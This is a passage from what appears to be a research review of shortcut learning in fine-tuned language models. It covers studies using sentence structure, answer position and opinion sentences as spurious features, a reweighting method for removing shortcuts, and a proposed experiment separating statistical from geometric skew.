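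Larger models also learned these correlations. The 8, 70 and 405 billion parameter versions of Tülu 3 were all fine-tuned on the same examples, and each showed the learned habits that the researchers measured. Later training on preferred answers and with reinforcement learning strengthened some habits and weakened others, with no clear pattern.

### Sentence structure in place of subject matter

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) built a training set of 21,606 examples in which sentence structure was the spurious feature. Each example linked two names, such as a city and its country. Every type of relation had its own sequence of parts of speech, so one grammatical pattern always went with countries and another with genres. The wording was deliberately vague ("is generally understood to have a fundamental association with"), so the correct answer stayed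 the same if a pair was put into another relation's pattern.

They fine-tuned three sizes of the open model OLMo-2 on this set. The table shows the accuracy of the instruction-tuned versions.

| Parameters | Training wording | Paraphrase with a new structure | Another relation's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93% | 53% | 42% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 75% | 51% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 84% | 40% |

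Accuracy fell by 41 to 54 percentage points when the wording came from another relation. For the smallest model, much of this drop may have little to do with subject matter, since an unfamiliar paraphrase alone lowered accuracy by 40 points. The largest model's results are much better evidence of a learned link between structure and subject. Its accuracy fell by only 10 points on the paraphrase but by 54 on a sentence pattern it had seen with a different subject.

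Shaib and colleagues varied model size and test wording, but not the proportions in the training data. Each relation always had its own pattern (p = 1), so there was no minority group in which either skew could arise. Training a second model on the same pairs with the patterns shuffled would show how much of the drop comes from the correlation.

They also tested models that other developers had trained. In a tweet sentiment task, they replaced words in the prompt with synonyms and compared templates they classed as in-domain and cross-domain. Accuracy was 85% in-domain and 48% cross-domain for OLMo-2-7B, 100% and 44% for GPT-4o-mini, and 69% and 36% for GPT-4o. They call their results for the GPT-4o models and Llama 4 speculative because they could not confirm that these models were trained on the relevant data.

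The comparison has another weakness, which also affects OLMo-2. A template counted as in-domain for an example if the model had answered correctly with it, and as cross-domain otherwise. Any model sensitive to wording would therefore tend to do better with synonyms of the templates it had already got right, even if it had never learned to link structure with subject.

### Correct answers at option C

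*Do Latent Tokens Think?* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) studies COCONUT, a method that replaces a model's written reasoning steps with internal vectors. The spurious feature was the position of the correct answer. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, rearranged so that about 75% of the correct answers were option C. The model, the training method and the evenly balanced test set stayed the same.

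Overall accuracy fell only slightly, but about 70% of the model's wrong answers were now option C, compared with about 30% after training on the original data. If errors were spread evenly over the four letters, the figure would be 25%.

This is a case of class imbalance, because the letter is itself the label. When a question's content leaves the answer uncertain, favoring C improves expected accuracy if new questions have the same answer proportions as the training questions. Suppose the content of a question makes B 60% likely, C 20%, and A and D 10% each. If the other letters share the remaining quarter of the training answers equally, C is correct nine times as often as any one of them. Weighting by these proportions raises the probability of C to 69%. The noise account is therefore enough to explain the result, although statistical or geometric skew could have added to it.

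The experiment also does not show whether reasoning in internal vectors made the bias worse, because the biased test did not include a model trained to write out its reasoning. Zhang and colleagues suggest that gradient descent favours features that are easy to learn, but call this explanation largely speculative.

### A varied correlation level

The study closest in design to the image experiments is *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026). In one task, models judged whether the solution to a math problem was correct. The researchers added an opinion such as "I think this solution is incorrect" to the end of the prompt for a fraction p of the incorrect solutions and 1 − p of the correct ones. The other prompts stated the opposite opinion or none. The researchers changed p by reassigning these sentences among the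 same solutions. In a second task, models distinguished attorneys from paralegals in short biographies, with gender as the spurious feature.

They fine-tuned six open models at three values of p and reversed the correlation at test time. The table gives the average AUROC for telling the two classes apart. The "noise only" columns are our rough estimates of the AUROC of a predictor that optimally uses the training correlation. These estimates assume that the evidence in the content is as strong as it is for models trained on balanced data, and that its log-odds follow a bell curve within each class.

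| Task and training loss | p = 0.5 | p = 0.75 | p = 0.75, noise only | p = 0.95 | p = 0.95, noise only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, whole text | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Math, answer only | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Occupation, whole text | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Occupation, answer only | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.46 |

The sharp drop on the math task is roughly what we would expect under the noise account. Even with balanced training, the models were poor at judging solutions, so the opinion provided a good deal of information that they could not derive themselves.

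On the occupation task at p = 0.95, where the content is much clearer, the models did worse than the estimate. One of the skews could explain the gap, but the result doesn't show which one, because raising p reduces both the number and the variety of minority examples.

### When a correlation in the data has little effect

Models do not always rely on strong correlations in their training data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) searched MultiNLI for surface patterns that correlate with a label, edited examples to remove each pattern while preserving the meaning, and measured whether the predictions of two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, changed. Although both models had trained on the same data, BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns tested and RoBERTa on six. RoBERTa relied on none of the patterns associated with contradiction. On a sentiment task, the same procedure found no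 patterns that the models relied on.

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared training sets with 10% and 90% spurious examples, using three training methods on Llama models of three sizes. Accuracy was often lower with 90% spurious examples, but on some math tasks it was similar or slightly higher.

These percentages differ from the correlation levels in the cow and camel example. In several tasks, the spurious examples pair a correct answer containing an irrelevant word with an incorrect answer that lacks it. The other examples don't pair the word with incorrect answers, so even at 10% there is no true minority group. Other tasks restricted the answers, for example to numbers from 1 to 5. This changes the invariant features between training and testing, which violates the second constraint on easy tasks.

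### What a trained model leaves undetermined

The training proportions matter even to someone who wants to remove a shortcut after training. Matton and colleagues do this by editing the shortcut in a test input, running the model on every version and averaging the predictions. They proved that the best predictor that ignores the shortcut has the form

f*(x) = Σ_s P_train(s | content of x) · M(x with shortcut s),

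where M is the trained model's predicted probability. Each weight is the probability, in the training data, that content like this came with shortcut value s. In general, the trained model and unlabelled test data are not enough to recover these weights.

For example, suppose that two classes are equally common and that a model gives an input a 99.4% probability of belonging to the first class with one shortcut value and 32% with the other. If the first shortcut value accompanied 95% of the first class in training and 5% of the second, the ideal prediction is 90%. If it instead accompanied about 99.5% of the first class and 37% of the second, the model's outputs would be the same, but the ideal prediction would be 98%.

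The weights can be recovered under two strong assumptions. The model's probability for a whole text must match the training distribution, and the edited versions must differ in probability only because of the shortcut. The first assumption is more plausible when the model is fine-tuned on the whole text rather than on the answer alone. At p = 0.95 on the occupation task, weights estimated this way gave an AUROC of 0.93 after whole-text fine-tuning and 0.81 after answer-only fine-tuning.

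Equal weights are safer when only the ranking matters. In theory they rank examples as well as the ideal weights do, and in practice they gave 0.91 and 0.95 on the same task. But they distort the probabilities. In the example above, they would give 66% whichever training distribution was the real one.

### Duplicated against distinct examples

None of these experiments repeats the duplication test from image networks on a language model. Nobody appears to have fine-tuned language models on duplicated and on distinct examples, then compared how much they rely on a shortcut.

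The nearest study, *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026), measured reasoning instead. It kept the number of training updates fixed and varied the number of distinct worked solutions in the training data. Olmo3-7B scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher after 128 passes through 400 examples than after one pass through 51,200. Repeating the whole set kept the proportions of any groups within it roughly the same.

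*Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) reports that repeating the same text improved performance up to about 20 exposures and then sharply reduced it. When the text was paraphrased instead, models with at least 7 billion parameters kept improving until about 40 exposures. Large training batches removed most of this difference. Experiments on shortcuts therefore have to separate the effect of repetition from the effect of unequal groups.

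Opinion sentences would suit such an experiment because a researcher can attach any opinion to any statement without changing anything else. The statements, such as short sums, should be simple enough for the model to judge almost perfectly after balanced training. That would rule out the noise explanation, which accounts for much of the math result above. The researcher could then separate the skews using four training sets built from 3,600 statements.

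| Training set | Opinion agrees with the label | Opinion disagrees | Intended skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3,600 statements, once each | The same 3,600, once each | Neither |
| Unequal counts | 3,600 statements, 9 times each | The same 3,600, once each | Statistical |
| Unequal variety | 3,600 statements, once each | 400 of them, 9 times each | Geometric |
| Both | 3,600 statements, once each | 400 of them, once each | Both |

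Every model should train for the same number of updates and be tested throughout training on new statements whose opinions are mostly wrong. If the linear theory carries over, reliance on the opinion should fade during training when the groups differ in count and grow when they differ in variety. A fifth set, with the same 400 statements repeated nine times in both groups, would measure the effect of repetition when the groups are balanced.
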